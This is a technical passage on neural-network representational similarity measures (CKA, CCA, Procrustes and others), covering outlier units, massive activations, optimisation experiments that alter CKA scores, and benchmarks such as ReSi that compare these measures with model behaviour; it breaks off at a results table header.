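Debiasing CKA fully protects against a lone outlier only if the outlier moves in a direction along which the other examples don't vary. In that case, only its diagonal entry in the kernel matrix changes, and debiased CKA ignores that entry, so the score stays at exactly 1. If the other examples do vary along that direction, the outlier's similarities to them grow as well. With 10,000 examples and variance spread over 25 directions, the score falls to 0.71 when the outlier is at about 70 times the typical distance, and eventually to nearly 0 as it moves farther. Debiasing also fails against a group of outliers that move together, because their large similarities to one another lie off the diagonal.

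Bangachev and colleagues question how much of CKA's rise with layer width comes from chance overlap. If chance were the explanation, the embeddings of different examples should be closer to right angles with one another in wider models, but they found no such trend across their 30 sets of embeddings. The feature directions they extracted from the embeddings did get closer to right angles in wider models. They propose that wider models have room to keep features apart, so the features interfere less and the models really become more alike. Debiasing removes only the part of the rise that comes from chance.

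## What it means for a measure to track function

Removing an outlier unit before a comparison makes sense only if the network's behavior doesn't depend on that unit. Activations alone can't show whether it does, so researchers also look at the networks' behavior. A measure tracks function if it gives large differences between networks that behave differently and small ones between networks that behave alike.

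No measure has passed every test of this kind. CKA can miss damage that makes a layer much less useful, while projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) is very sensitive to changes in random seed alone. Many language models rely on their outlier units, so a measure that ignores these units can fail to track function.

### Functional yardsticks

The simplest way to compare how two models function is the accuracy difference, the gap between their shares of correct answers. It doesn't show which inputs each model gets right. If two classifiers are each right on 90 of 100 images, their accuracy difference is 0, but they may fail on the same ten images or on two separate sets of ten.

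Disagreement is the share of inputs for which two models predict different classes, whether or not either is correct. For models with error rates $e$ and $e'$, Klabunde and colleagues give its possible range as $|e-e'|$ to $\min(e+e',1)$. The two classifiers above can disagree on between 0 and 20% of the images. A disagreement of 20% is much closer to the maximum for two accurate models than for two inaccurate ones.

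Disagreement ignores confidence, which the Jensen–Shannon divergence includes. For one input, let $p$ and $q$ be the two models' output probabilities and $m$ their average. The divergence is

$$\tfrac12\sum_c p_c\ln\frac{p_c}{m_c}+\tfrac12\sum_c q_c\ln\frac{q_c}{m_c},$$

and researchers average it over inputs. Suppose the only classes are cat and dog. If one model gives "cat" a probability of 0.51 and the other 0.99, they predict the same class, but the divergence is 0.19 out of a possible 0.69. With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 they disagree, yet the divergence is only 0.0002.

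Two models can also agree on easy inputs but differ on harder ones. Researchers test for this by measuring accuracy on shifted data, meaning inputs that differ systematically from the training data, such as blurred photographs.

Probing accuracy evaluates a single layer. A researcher freezes the network, trains a simple classifier to predict some property from the layer's activations, and tests it on new examples. High accuracy means that the property is easy to read from the layer, but it doesn't show that the network uses that property.

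Model stitching tests more directly whether a model's later layers can use a representation. The researcher joins the early layers of one model to the late layers of another through a small connecting layer, and trains only that layer. If the combined model performs about as well as the one that supplied the late layers, the late layers can use the early layers' output after the connecting layer transforms it. The result depends on how flexible the connecting layer is, and varies somewhat between training runs.

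### Why geometry might reflect function

Harvey and colleagues give an argument for expecting similar geometry to go with similar function:

1. If a linear decoder can read some information from a layer, the next layers have easy access to it.
2. What a linear decoder can read may therefore reflect the layer's role in the network.
3. Shifting or rotating the activations doesn't change how well a linear decoder performs, even with a penalty on large weights. CKA and Procrustes distance ignore these same changes.
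4. Such measures may therefore capture something about the layer's role.

The weakest step is inferring that a network uses a property because the property is easy to decode, since the network may never use it. Harvey and colleagues acknowledge this by calling decoding accuracy a possibly imperfect proxy for function. Shared invariances also don't show that a measure gives the right weight to the changes it detects.

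### CKA and CCA as agreement between decoders

For CKA and CCA, Harvey and colleagues make the link to decoding exact. Let $z$ be a list of target values, one for each of $n$ examples. A linear decoder predicts them as $Xw$, with the weights $w$ that maximise

$$\frac1n z^{\mathsf T}Xw-\frac12\left(\frac an\lVert Xw\rVert^2+b\lVert w\rVert^2\right).$$

The first term rewards predictions that line up with the targets. The constant $a$ penalises large predictions, and $b$ penalises large weights.

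Like the result on Procrustes distance, this comparison fits a decoder to each representation for the same random targets, but it averages the inner product of the two predictions and normalises it so that identical representations score 1. Different penalties on the decoders give different similarity scores.

| Penalty | Agreement between the decoders |
|---|---|
| On weights only ($a=0$) | Linear CKA |
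| On predictions only ($a=1$, $b=0$) | Mean squared canonical correlation |
| On both ($a=1$, $b=\kappa$) | Canonical ridge, which lies between the two |

Writing the prediction in principal directions explains the difference. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$, the best prediction is

$$Xw=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{a\lambda_i+b}\,\langle u_i,z\rangle\,u_i.$$

With a penalty on weights only, the decoder reproduces each part of the target in proportion to the variance along that direction. In the shared-unit case, the outlier's part comes out 100 times as strong as any other, and the score is 0.990. With a penalty on predictions only, all directions count equally and the score is 0.01. CKA is therefore the better measure if later layers can't use the large weights needed to read weak directions, and CCA is better if they can. A trained layer is probably somewhere in between.

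Both results assume random targets that are uncorrelated across examples, so two photographs of the same dog are no more likely to have similar targets than a photograph of a dog and one of a truck. In real tasks, similar inputs usually have similar targets. CKA and CCA therefore average over many tasks that nobody would train a network to do.

A researcher interested in one task can instead compute the agreement for that task alone. In the shared-unit case, the two decoders agree perfectly if the targets follow the outlier unit, and not at all if the targets follow one of the hundred unrelated directions.

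### Similar behaviour with different representations

If two models produce different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But models with different representations can still behave alike, as Klabunde and colleagues point out. Harvey and colleagues cite Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019), who found that recurrent networks with different architectures solved a task in similar ways but had different geometry. Harvey and colleagues also cite Lampinen and colleagues (2024), who found that the order in which a network learns several tasks can affect its geometry.

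Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove a version of this asymmetry. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be two representations and $T$ the correct answers to a task. They call the representations functionally similar for the task if

$$I(Z_2;T\mid Z_1)=I(Z_1;T\mid Z_2)=0,$$

where $I(A;B\mid C)$ is the information that $A$ adds about $B$ when $C$ is already known. In other words, neither representation contains anything about the answers that the other lacks. The representations are representationally similar if the same equation holds with the input itself in place of $T$.

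If representational similarity means containing the same information about the input, it implies functional similarity for every task whose answers depend only on the input. For example, two representations that contain the same information about a photograph also contain the same information about which animal it shows. Functional similarity does not imply representational similarity, because two networks can both identify the animal even if only one keeps the background colour.

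These definitions ignore how hard the information is to extract. Almudévar and Ortega therefore restrict the comparison to a chosen family of maps, such as rotations or all affine maps (linear maps plus a shift), and compute two scores.

- The functional score is the accuracy of the stitched model divided by that of the intact model.
- The representational score is the share of one representation's variance that the best map from the other can explain.

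Both scores use the lower result from the two directions of prediction, because a network can lose information from one layer to the next. An early layer may then predict a later one well, but not the other way round.

In tests on 58 trained image networks and 12,459 pairs of layers, the probability that stitching preserved more than 95% of the accuracy approached 1 as the representational score approached 1. Many pairs with low representational scores also passed the 95% mark. High representational similarity was thus sufficient for functional similarity but not necessary. The experiments covered only image classifiers with similar architectures and included no transformers.

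Functional similarity also depended on how detailed the task was. The CIFAR-100 dataset has 100 classes grouped into 20 broader ones. For the same networks, functional similarity scores were almost always at least as high with the 20 broad classes as with the 100 narrow ones.

A high CKA doesn't provide the same guarantee. In the fully connected networks tested, CKA closely followed the representational score for rotation plus rescaling ($R^2=0.937$). But an outlier unit can keep CKA high when that score is low. In the shared-unit case, CKA is 0.990, while rotation plus rescaling explains only 25% of the variance and an affine map explains 50%.

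A high share of explained variance doesn't strictly guarantee similar function, because the proof covers only perfect similarity. In the noise case, an affine map explains 99% of the variance, but a task that depends on the other 1% could still fail.

### Testing measures against behaviour

Ding and colleagues propose a systematic test of whether similarity measures track function. In their test, a measure should respond to changes that affect behaviour (sensitivity) and not to changes that don't (specificity).

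The first test of specificity compared five pairs of BERT language models that differed only in random seed. PWCCA placed layer 7 of one model further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer in its own model, so seed had a larger effect than depth. CKA could distinguish the other model's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the same model. Procrustes distance could do so only for layers at least four or five apart.

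To test sensitivity, they ran the earlier deletion experiment on BERT's last layer. A measure counts as detecting the deletion once it shows a larger change than a new seed causes. They also trained a probe to classify the sentiment of film reviews, where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Measure | Components deleted before it registered the change | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Before any deletion | 0% | 80% |
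| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect the change until only about 23 of the layer's 768 components were left, by which point the probe had lost more than half its accuracy above chance. CKA was thus the most specific and least sensitive of the three measures, PWCCA was the least specific and most sensitive, and Procrustes distance was in between.

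These tests assume that a new seed makes no important difference, which isn't always true. Ding and colleagues therefore also ran a more general procedure:

1. Collect representations that differ in some respect, such as random seed, layer depth or the number of deleted components.
2. Choose a functional yardstick, and take the representation with the highest accuracy on it as the reference.
3. For every other representation, compute its accuracy gap from the reference and its distance from the reference under the measure.
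4. Report the rank correlation between the gaps and the distances.

The table gives Spearman correlations, with BERT models in the first six rows and small image classifiers in the last three. A correlation near 1 means the measure ranks the representations in nearly the same order as the yardstick does.

| What varied | Functional yardstick | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer depth | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
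| Seed and layer depth | Probe: sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe: sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
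| Seed and layer depth | Probe: 100 image classes | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| Seed and layer depth | Probe: house numbers | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| Seed | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.060 | 0.041 | – |

PWCCA has no image results because the layers had more units than there were examples.

Ding and colleagues used 100 copies of BERT, fine-tuned with different seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies did about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy on misleading pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures partly tracked these differences in accuracy, even though they were computed only from activations on ordinary pairs. Some of the sensitivity to seeds that looked like a fault in the first test therefore reflects real differences in behaviour.

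No measure did well on antonyms or numerical reasoning, and neither Procrustes distance nor CKA did well on corrupted images. Ding and colleagues offer these tests as challenge sets for future measures. They suggest that the measures may have done poorly because accuracy varied too little between models, or because variation from two kinds of seed is harder to separate.

Ding and colleagues favour Procrustes distance because it was usually close to the best measure, but its overall lead was small. Its average correlation on the language tests was 0.580, compared with 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA, and it was level with CKA on images.

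The procedure also reduces behaviour to one accuracy figure, so it treats equally accurate models as functionally identical even if they fail on different inputs. Its deletion test removes the weakest directions first, so any dominant direction remains until almost the end. The test therefore shows whether a measure responds to the loss of weak directions, but not whether an outlier distorts it. Later benchmarks test more measures and more kinds of behaviour.

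### Outlier units can do real work

The strongest objection to outlier-robust measures is that the network's performance may depend on its outliers. Researchers test this by ablation, which means switching units off and measuring how much performance drops.

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, identified two outlier units among the 768 in BERT-base. They disabled both in every layer by zeroing the weights that scale and shift them. The model's loss when predicting missing words rose from 2.30 to 4.53, while disabling two random units raised it only to 2.31. On language tasks for which they had already fine-tuned BERT, disabling the two outliers lowered scores by 8.6 to 44.1 points, while disabling random pairs changed the average score by at most 1.1.

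The two units had different functions. Disabling one of them lowered the score on a test of sentence similarity by 23.4 points but the score on a test of grammar by only about 2. Disabling the other lowered the scores by 4.4 and 22.2 points, respectively.

Kovaleva and colleagues found similar effects in XLNet and GPT-2. In the same models, Timkey and van Schijndel saw little change after zeroing the units that dominate cosine similarity. The results may conflict because Kovaleva and colleagues mainly looked for units with extreme weights, while Timkey and van Schijndel looked for units that contribute heavily to cosine similarity.

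In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied the last layer of eight newer language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a unit as an outlier if its activation was among the most extreme 1% for at least half of 50,000 inputs. The table shows how often each model predicted the next word correctly before and after they set these units to zero. The third column gives the units' average size in standard deviations above the mean.

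| Model | Outlier units | Average size | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-12b | 36 | 9.8 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| mistral-7b | 28 | 9.6 | 46.6% | 41.9% |
| llama-8b | 12 | 11.9 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| olmo2-13b | 24 | 10.8 | 52.1% | 41.0% |
| qwen-14b | 38 | 8.8 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| stable-12b | 23 | 9.2 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| gemma-9b | 6 | 17.2 | 48.4% | 48.0% |
| opt-13b | 4 | 29.1 | 42.7% | 42.5% |

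Zeroing the same number of random units never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. In most of the models, the outlier units raise the probability of common words such as "the" and "in", which is a sensible default when predicting text. Opt-13b and gemma-9b have the most extreme outliers but hardly depend on them. In opt-13b, the outliers' contributions to the output roughly cancel. The size of a unit's activations is therefore a poor guide to whether the model depends on it.

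Massive activations, which occur only at particular tokens, raise a different problem. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found up to four of them in a typical layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest around 2,500, while the median activation was 0.2. The team changed these values in the layer where they first appear and measured the model's average accuracy on five sets of questions.

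| Intervention | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.95% | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | 36.75% | 37.50% |
| Set to their average value | 68.94% | 71.92% |

The model performs much worse when the activations are set to zero, but about as well as before when they are set to their average. It therefore depends on them, even though they contain almost no information about the particular input. Sun and colleagues conclude that they act as fixed biases, constants that the model adds regardless of the text.

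Similarity measures compare how activations vary across inputs, so they can easily miss the loss of a value that is constant across inputs. If each row of the representation matrix represents the first token of a different text, a massive activation is nearly the same in every row, and centring removes it. Setting that activation to zero would then have little effect on CKA, Procrustes similarity or CCA.

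If the rows are all the tokens of many long texts, the few tokens with massive activations are outlier examples. Zeroing these activations makes the model's accuracy collapse and can greatly change linear CKA. The Triplet Similarity Index and neighbourhood overlap based on Euclidean distance would barely change at that layer.

Researchers disagree about whether transformers need massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that some ways of normalising activations eliminate massive activations while preserving attention sinks, the tokens that attract most of a model's attention. It concludes that models exploit massive activations but don't strictly need them. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tests a modified architecture and argues that they have a functional role. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), loosening the rigid activation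 pattern at the affected token improved performance on several tasks. When comparing two existing models, though, the relevant question is whether those models rely on their massive activations, regardless of whether a different design could do without them.

A robust measure can miss a change that affects a model's predictions. The last layer of pythia-12b has 5,120 units, 36 of which are outliers. Setting those 36 to zero lowers the model's next-word accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%. But mean CCA between the original layer and the altered copy is exactly 1, because each of the remaining 5,084 units is identical in both. Standardising the units before applying CKA also gives the outliers little weight, because they then hold only 0.7% of the variance.

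Some of that loss in accuracy may come from removing the unit's average value, since zeroing a unit removes both its average and its variation across inputs. Centred measures depend only on the variation, so setting the unit to its average, as Sun and colleagues did, would be a fairer test of whether such a measure should give it weight.

A network's reliance on an outlier unit doesn't justify giving that unit most of the weight in a comparison. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled BERT's two outliers before fine-tuning instead of after, the model lost only 0.7 to 2.9 points, so the rest of the network could largely compensate for them. A model with the outliers and one without them can therefore perform almost equally well, and a measure that the outliers dominate would exaggerate the difference between the two models.

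## Raising or lowering a score without changing function

Ding and colleagues tested measures by correlating their scores with behaviour across a collection of models. A researcher can also change a representation and check whether its score and its function change together. Some experiments keep a network's behaviour fixed and try to change the score. Others maximize the score and check whether the representation also encodes task information.

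Researchers have changed CKA drastically with little loss of network accuracy, and artificial data can reach a CKA near 1 with the data they imitate without containing the same task information. These results show that such mismatches between CKA and function are possible, but not how often they occur between trained networks.

### High CKA between unlike networks

Davari and colleagues compared three versions of a nine-layer image classifier. They trained one normally on CIFAR-10, trained another on random labels so that it could only memorise the images, and left the third untrained. In the early layers, CKA between the normal network and each of the others was relatively high, whether or not the networks started from the same random weights. But the weights of the first two layers formed very different patterns, and linear probes on those layers suggested that their features differed in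 how useful they were for classification.

A likely explanation is that early layers are still close to linear functions of the pixels, and even random weights roughly preserve the inner products between images. The representations in all three networks would then have roughly the same geometry as the images. If so, the high CKA correctly reflects that shared geometry but isn't evidence that the networks learned similar features.

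### Moving a class without changing its labels

The theorem on moving a subset of examples implies that CKA can fall even when a classifier's decisions stay the same. To test this, Davari and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the activations of 10,000 training images in the last layer before the output, and it labelled about 91% of them correctly. They then shifted the activations of one class in a direction that didn't cross the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and shifted activations quickly fell to about 0, although a single linear classifier could still label both versions with over 90% accuracy.

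A linear classifier gives each class a score $\langle w,x\rangle+b$, where $w$ contains the weights for that class. Moving $x$ by $cv$ changes the score by $c\langle w,v\rangle$, which is 0 if the direction $v$ is at right angles to $w$. A classifier with ten classes has only ten weight vectors, so any layer with more than ten units has directions that don't affect any of the scores. CKA still weights movement along these directions by the square of its variance.

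### Drawing pictures in a CKA heatmap

Davari and colleagues then retrained whole networks to produce CKA heatmaps of their choice. Let $f^*$ be the original network, $f$ the copy they retrain, $M_{ij}$ the CKA between layers $i$ and $j$ of the copy, and $T_{ij}$ the value they want. The copy minimises

$$L_{\text{distill}}\big(f^*(X),f(X)\big)+\lambda\sum_{i,j}\ln\cosh\,(M_{ij}-T_{ij}).$$

The first term penalises outputs that differ from the original network's. The second penalises differences from the target heatmap, and is roughly quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 500. If accuracy on validation images has dropped by more than a set tolerance, the algorithm multiplies $\lambda$ by 0.8 to protect the outputs. Otherwise it divides $\lambda$ by 0.8 to bring the heatmap closer to the target.

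The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images. For RBF CKA, the bandwidth $\sigma$ is a multiple of the median distance between examples.

| Network and measure | Original | First and last layers made similar | All layers made similar | All layers made dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, linear CKA | 85.9% | 85.4% | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| Convolutional network, RBF CKA, $\sigma=0.8$ | 85.9% | 85.5% | 85.4% | 84.3% |
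| Convolutional network, RBF CKA, $\sigma=0.4$ | 85.9% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 81.7% |
| Vision transformer | 88.7% | 88.3% | 88.5% | 85.2% |

Raising the similarity between layers lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points. Lowering the similarity between all layers sometimes reduced accuracy more, by 3.5 points in the vision transformer and 4.2 points for one version of RBF CKA.

They also produced heatmaps that roughly resembled a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. A closer match lowered accuracy further.

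The CKA heatmaps of wide networks contain large squares of high similarity, called the block structure. Davari and colleagues also trained ResNet-34 classifiers two, four and five times the normal width to match the heatmap of a normal-width network, and the patterns typical of wide networks disappeared. Accuracy was 93.2% to 94.1%, compared with 93.7% to 93.9% before, so these networks don't need the block structure to perform well. The new heatmaps still resembled the target on microscope images of lymph-node tissue, which look nothing like the training data.

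The objective specifies only the heatmap and the outputs, not how the activations should change. Retraining the convolutional network to make all its layers similar moved a group of images from a single class far away from the rest, the same kind of shift that the researchers had earlier made by hand.

Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the networks behave identically. Two classifiers with accuracies of 85.9% and 85.4% could disagree on 0.5% to 28.7% of the images. The penalty on changed outputs should keep disagreement low, but Davari and colleagues report accuracy rather than disagreement. Average accuracy on corrupted versions of the test images was also nearly unchanged, at 65.5% to 66.0% compared with 66.0% for the original.

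Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, had earlier lowered CKA at a single layer by stitching a ResNet to itself through a linear layer. This layer initially changed nothing, and they trained it to lower CKA while preserving the network's performance. CKA between the original and transformed activations fell below 0.7, while accuracy stayed essentially the same. CKA averaged 0.92 when they stitched together ResNets trained from different random starts, so by this measure a network can be less similar to a working version of itself than to a separately trained network.

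### Building data with a high score

Cloos and colleagues optimised similarity scores directly. They took neural recordings from five monkey experiments, covering brain areas from visual to motor cortex, and generated random Gaussian data of the same shape. They then used a gradient-based optimiser to adjust the random data until its similarity score with the recording was near 1.

During the optimisation, they tracked two things:

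- **Task information.** They trained a linear classifier on the artificial data to decode a variable from the experiment, such as the direction in which the monkey was reaching, and tested it on held-out data.
- **Principal components.** They measured how much of each component of the recording a linear combination of the artificial data's columns could explain.

In two of the experiments, monkeys watched moving coloured dots and judged either their colour or their motion, depending on a cue. The variable to decode was which of the two the monkey had to judge. For one of these recordings, from the frontal eye field, data optimised for CKA never matched the recording's decoding accuracy, even at scores near the maximum.

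The same happened with linear regression without regularisation or cross-validation, but that measure also overfits. The recording has 462 rows and 278 columns, so regression on pure noise of the same shape would explain about 60% of the variance.

CKA can stay high when a representation loses a task variable carried by a weak component. Suppose one component holds 50% of the variance and ten others hold 5% each, and the task variable lies entirely in one of the ten. Replacing that component with noise destroys the task information but leaves CKA at 0.991. Procrustes similarity falls to 0.95, and the angular Procrustes score that Cloos and colleagues use falls to 0.80. These values follow from the formulas they derived for replacing a component with noise, in which CKA depends on the square of the component's variance and Procrustes similarity depends on the variance.

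Cloos and colleagues found the same contrast in how the principal components were recovered. They counted a component as recovered once the artificial data had moved halfway from the initial explained variance to the highest. Weak components reached this point at much lower scores under angular Procrustes than under CKA.

Part of that gap comes from the scales of the scores. Angular CKA, the arccosine of CKA rescaled to run from 0 to 1, ranks pairs of representations exactly as CKA does, yet it also appeared more sensitive to weak components. It is fairer to compare which components the data have recovered at the same time. In their test with only two components, optimising angular Procrustes recovered the weaker one well before the end, whereas optimising CKA did not. Scale therefore doesn't fully explain the advantage of angular Procrustes.

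### No common threshold for a good score

Cloos and colleagues also asked what score the artificial data had to reach before it contained most of the task information, which they defined as decoding accuracy 90% of the way from chance to that of the real recording. For a recording from prefrontal cortex, the required score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures.

The required score also differs between recordings for the same measure. With angular Procrustes, it was about 0.5 for the prefrontal recording and about 0.8 for the frontal eye field recording, equivalent to Procrustes similarities of 0.71 and 0.95. The difference probably depends on how much variance is in the components that carry the task variable, since a score can be high without capturing low-variance components.

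The lack of a common scale matters for real models too. Cloos and colleagues trained recurrent neural networks on the two dot-judging tasks and compared them with the corresponding neural recordings. The choice of measure changed which networks scored as most similar to the brain data and whether the networks beat simple baselines, such as comparing one half of the recorded neurons with the other half.

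Decoding accuracy is an imperfect measure here. Some of the optimised data allowed better decoding than the recordings, which suggests that the optimisation removed noise. But deleting weak components from a recording didn't produce the same improvement, so Cloos and colleagues leave the cause unresolved.

### Optimising two scores at once

To find out whether a high score on one measure guarantees a high score on another, Cloos and colleagues optimised the artificial data $Y$ for two target scores at once. For a recording $X$, measures $A$ and $B$, and targets $a$ and $b$, they minimised

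$$\lvert A(X,Y)-a\rvert+\lvert B(X,Y)-b\rvert$$

over a grid of targets and recorded which combinations the optimiser could reach. This is how they found, on the frontal eye field recording, that a high angular Procrustes score guarantees a high CKA but not the reverse.

Pairs of representations with the same angular Procrustes score can have different CKA scores, depending on how the variance is distributed. Suppose a copy of a representation gains one new direction, uncorrelated with the others, that holds about 2.4% of the copy's variance. The angular Procrustes score between the original and the copy is 0.90 however the original variance is distributed. CKA is 0.99 if that variance is spread evenly over 25 directions, but 0.78 if it is spread evenly over 1,000.

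### What trained networks do

One example found by an optimiser is enough to refute the claim that a high CKA guarantees shared task information, or that a low CKA implies different behaviour. But because the optimiser searches for exceptions, its success doesn't show how often CKA is misleading in typical comparisons. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that many applications may not encounter these changes. They urge particular caution with models whose training procedure is unknown, and recommend using several measures.

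Cloos and colleagues used neural recordings, but their results may also apply to network activations. When they replaced the recordings with Gaussian noise that had the same variance in each component, the components appeared at nearly the same scores as before. The pattern therefore depended largely on the variance distribution rather than on anything specific to neurons, and networks with similar variance distributions should show it too. The noise test does not establish whether the weak components in those networks carry information that matters.

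Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed two-layer linear networks, whose output is $W_2W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ changes the hidden activations but not the output. Using this and other freedoms in choosing the weights, they arranged the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant while the network still solved its task perfectly.

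This freedom largely disappears if the weights must also be small. Among all networks that solve the task, those with the smallest sum of squared weights have the same inner products between examples, so linear CKA and Procrustes similarity between any two of them are 1. Braun and colleagues also found that requiring robustness to noise in the weights leaves little freedom, while requiring good generalisation or robustness to noise in the inputs doesn't restrict it in this way.

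Suppose a hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both 1. Multiplying the incoming weight by 100 and dividing the outgoing weight by 100 turns it into an outlier unit without changing the output. But the sum of squared weights rises from 2 to about 10,000, and any error in the outgoing weight now has 100 times the effect. Training often includes a penalty on large weights, called weight decay, which should discourage such extreme rescaling. It evidently doesn't prevent outliers altogether, since many trained language models have them.

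Misleading scores also occur without an adversary. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained small networks to output two features of varying difficulty and compared the networks using RSA with Euclidean distances. Two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even from two sets of features scored as less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only simple linear features. Simple features can dominate the variance, which gives them more influence on Euclidean distances.

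### Rank and neighbour measures

Neither Davari and colleagues nor Cloos and colleagues tested rank or neighbour measures in this way. Soares and colleagues came closest with their outlier experiment, but they moved examples without checking whether a network's behaviour stayed the same. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* reports that high RSA scores are easy to obtain between systems that classify objects differently. RSA doesn't always use ranks, so this result may not apply to its rank-based versions.

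Cloos and colleagues' optimisation method needs a score that changes smoothly with the data. Scores based on ranks or neighbour lists usually stay the same when one example moves slightly, so the optimiser can't tell which way to move it. Cloos and colleagues leave such measures to future work. A researcher could optimise a smooth approximation or use a search method that doesn't need gradients. The difficulty of optimising these scores directly is therefore not evidence that they track function better.

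Moving a whole class would probably affect the Triplet Similarity Index (TSI) and neighbour overlap less than it affects CKA. If ten equally large classes are about equally far apart and one moves very far away, TSI stays at roughly 0.9. Neighbour overlap computed with Euclidean distance hardly changes if most of each point's neighbours belong to its own class.

Rescaling a unit is a harder test. The table compares a layer of 100 independent Gaussian units of equal variance with a copy in which one unit is 100 times as large and its outgoing weights are 100 times as small, so the next layer receives the same input. The values are for 10,000 examples, and neighbour overlap uses each example's ten nearest neighbours.

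| Measure | Score between the original and the rescaled copy |
|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1 |
| Linear CKA after standardising units | 1 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.20 |
| Linear CKA | 0.10 |
| TSI | about 0.53 (chance level 0.5) |
| Mutual kNN overlap | below 0.1 |

TSI and neighbour overlap fail here because the enlarged unit dominates the distances before the ranking or neighbour search begins. The same rescaling works in a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so multiplying such a unit's input by 100 also multiplies its output by 100.

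## Benchmarks that compare measures with model behaviour

Ding and colleagues compared three measures on a small set of tests. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* (Hayne, Jung and Carter, 2024) extended Ding and colleagues' approach to high-dimensional representations in convolutional networks. Later benchmarks cover many more measures and architectures, and no measure has performed best in every case.

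ReSi, the broadest of these benchmarks, ranks linear CKA first for language models. This is surprising because researchers have documented outlier units most thoroughly in language models. But the ranking is based on few models and mostly on their last layers, and none of the benchmarks isolates the effect of outlier units.

### How ReSi works

Klabunde and colleagues tested 24 similarity measures on seven datasets and 14 architectures. The architectures are seven image classifiers, three language models (BERT, ALBERT and the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2) and four graph networks, which classify linked items such as papers that cite each other.

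Nobody knows how similar two representations are, so the benchmark uses two substitutes for the right answer. Grounding by prediction assumes that models with different outputs should also have different representations. Grounding by design uses groups of models, each trained differently by the researchers, and assumes that models in the same group should have more similar representations than models in different groups.

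| Test | What varies | What a good measure should do | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | Training seed | Give lower similarity to pairs with a larger accuracy gap | Prediction |
| Output difference | Training seed | Give lower similarity to pairs with more different predictions | Prediction |
| Label randomisation | Share of training labels that are random | Separate the groups | Design |
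| Shortcuts | How reliably an added cue reveals the label | Separate the groups | Design |
| Augmentation | How heavily the training inputs are distorted | Separate the groups | Design |
| Layer monotonicity | Distance between layers of one network | Give nearby layers higher similarity than distant ones | Design |

For the two prediction tests, Klabunde and colleagues train ten models that differ only in their seed, which gives 45 pairs. Across these pairs, they compute the Spearman correlation between the measure and the difference in behaviour. They define output difference as either disagreement between predicted classes or Jensen–Shannon divergence between output probabilities.

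In the image tests, the shortcut is a small coloured dot whose colour matches the class in some or all training images. In the text tests, it is an extra token that reveals the answer. The dots and tokens are random in the test data, so models that relied on them lose accuracy. Augmentation consists of adding noise to images, dropping links from graphs, or replacing, swapping and deleting words.

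Each group has five models. Klabunde and colleagues kept only groups whose accuracies separated clearly, so the group tests also reflect differences in behaviour. Their main score for these tests is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every same-group pair is rated more similar than every mixed pair. Random similarity scores would give an area roughly equal to the share of pairs that are in the same group, which is about 0.29 with three groups (30 of 105 pairs) and about 0.44 with two (20 of 45).

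### The overall ranking

Klabunde and colleagues ranked the measures within each combination of test, dataset and architecture, then compared the ranks by domain. CKA came first in language, eighth in vision and eleventh in graphs. Jaccard similarity of nearest neighbours was best in vision, and neighbourhood measures did well in graphs. Orthogonal Procrustes was in the top half in every domain. Measures based on CCA, topology or simple summary statistics were weaker overall.

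Ranking measures by score can exaggerate tiny differences. In the shortcut test for ResNet18, a small image classifier, 12 measures tied for first with a score of 1.00, and rank similarity came thirteenth with 0.99.

A measure's overall rank can also be a poor guide to how well it works on a particular network. On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, CKA did at least as well as Jaccard similarity on five of the six tests for ResNet18, even though Jaccard similarity ranked higher overall across the image networks.

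### Results for BERT

The table gives ReSi's results for BERT on SST-2, a dataset of film review sentences labelled positive or negative. The first two columns and the last show Spearman correlations, and the other three show areas under the precision–recall curve.

| Measure | Accuracy difference | Output divergence | Label randomisation | Shortcuts | Augmentation | Layer monotonicity |
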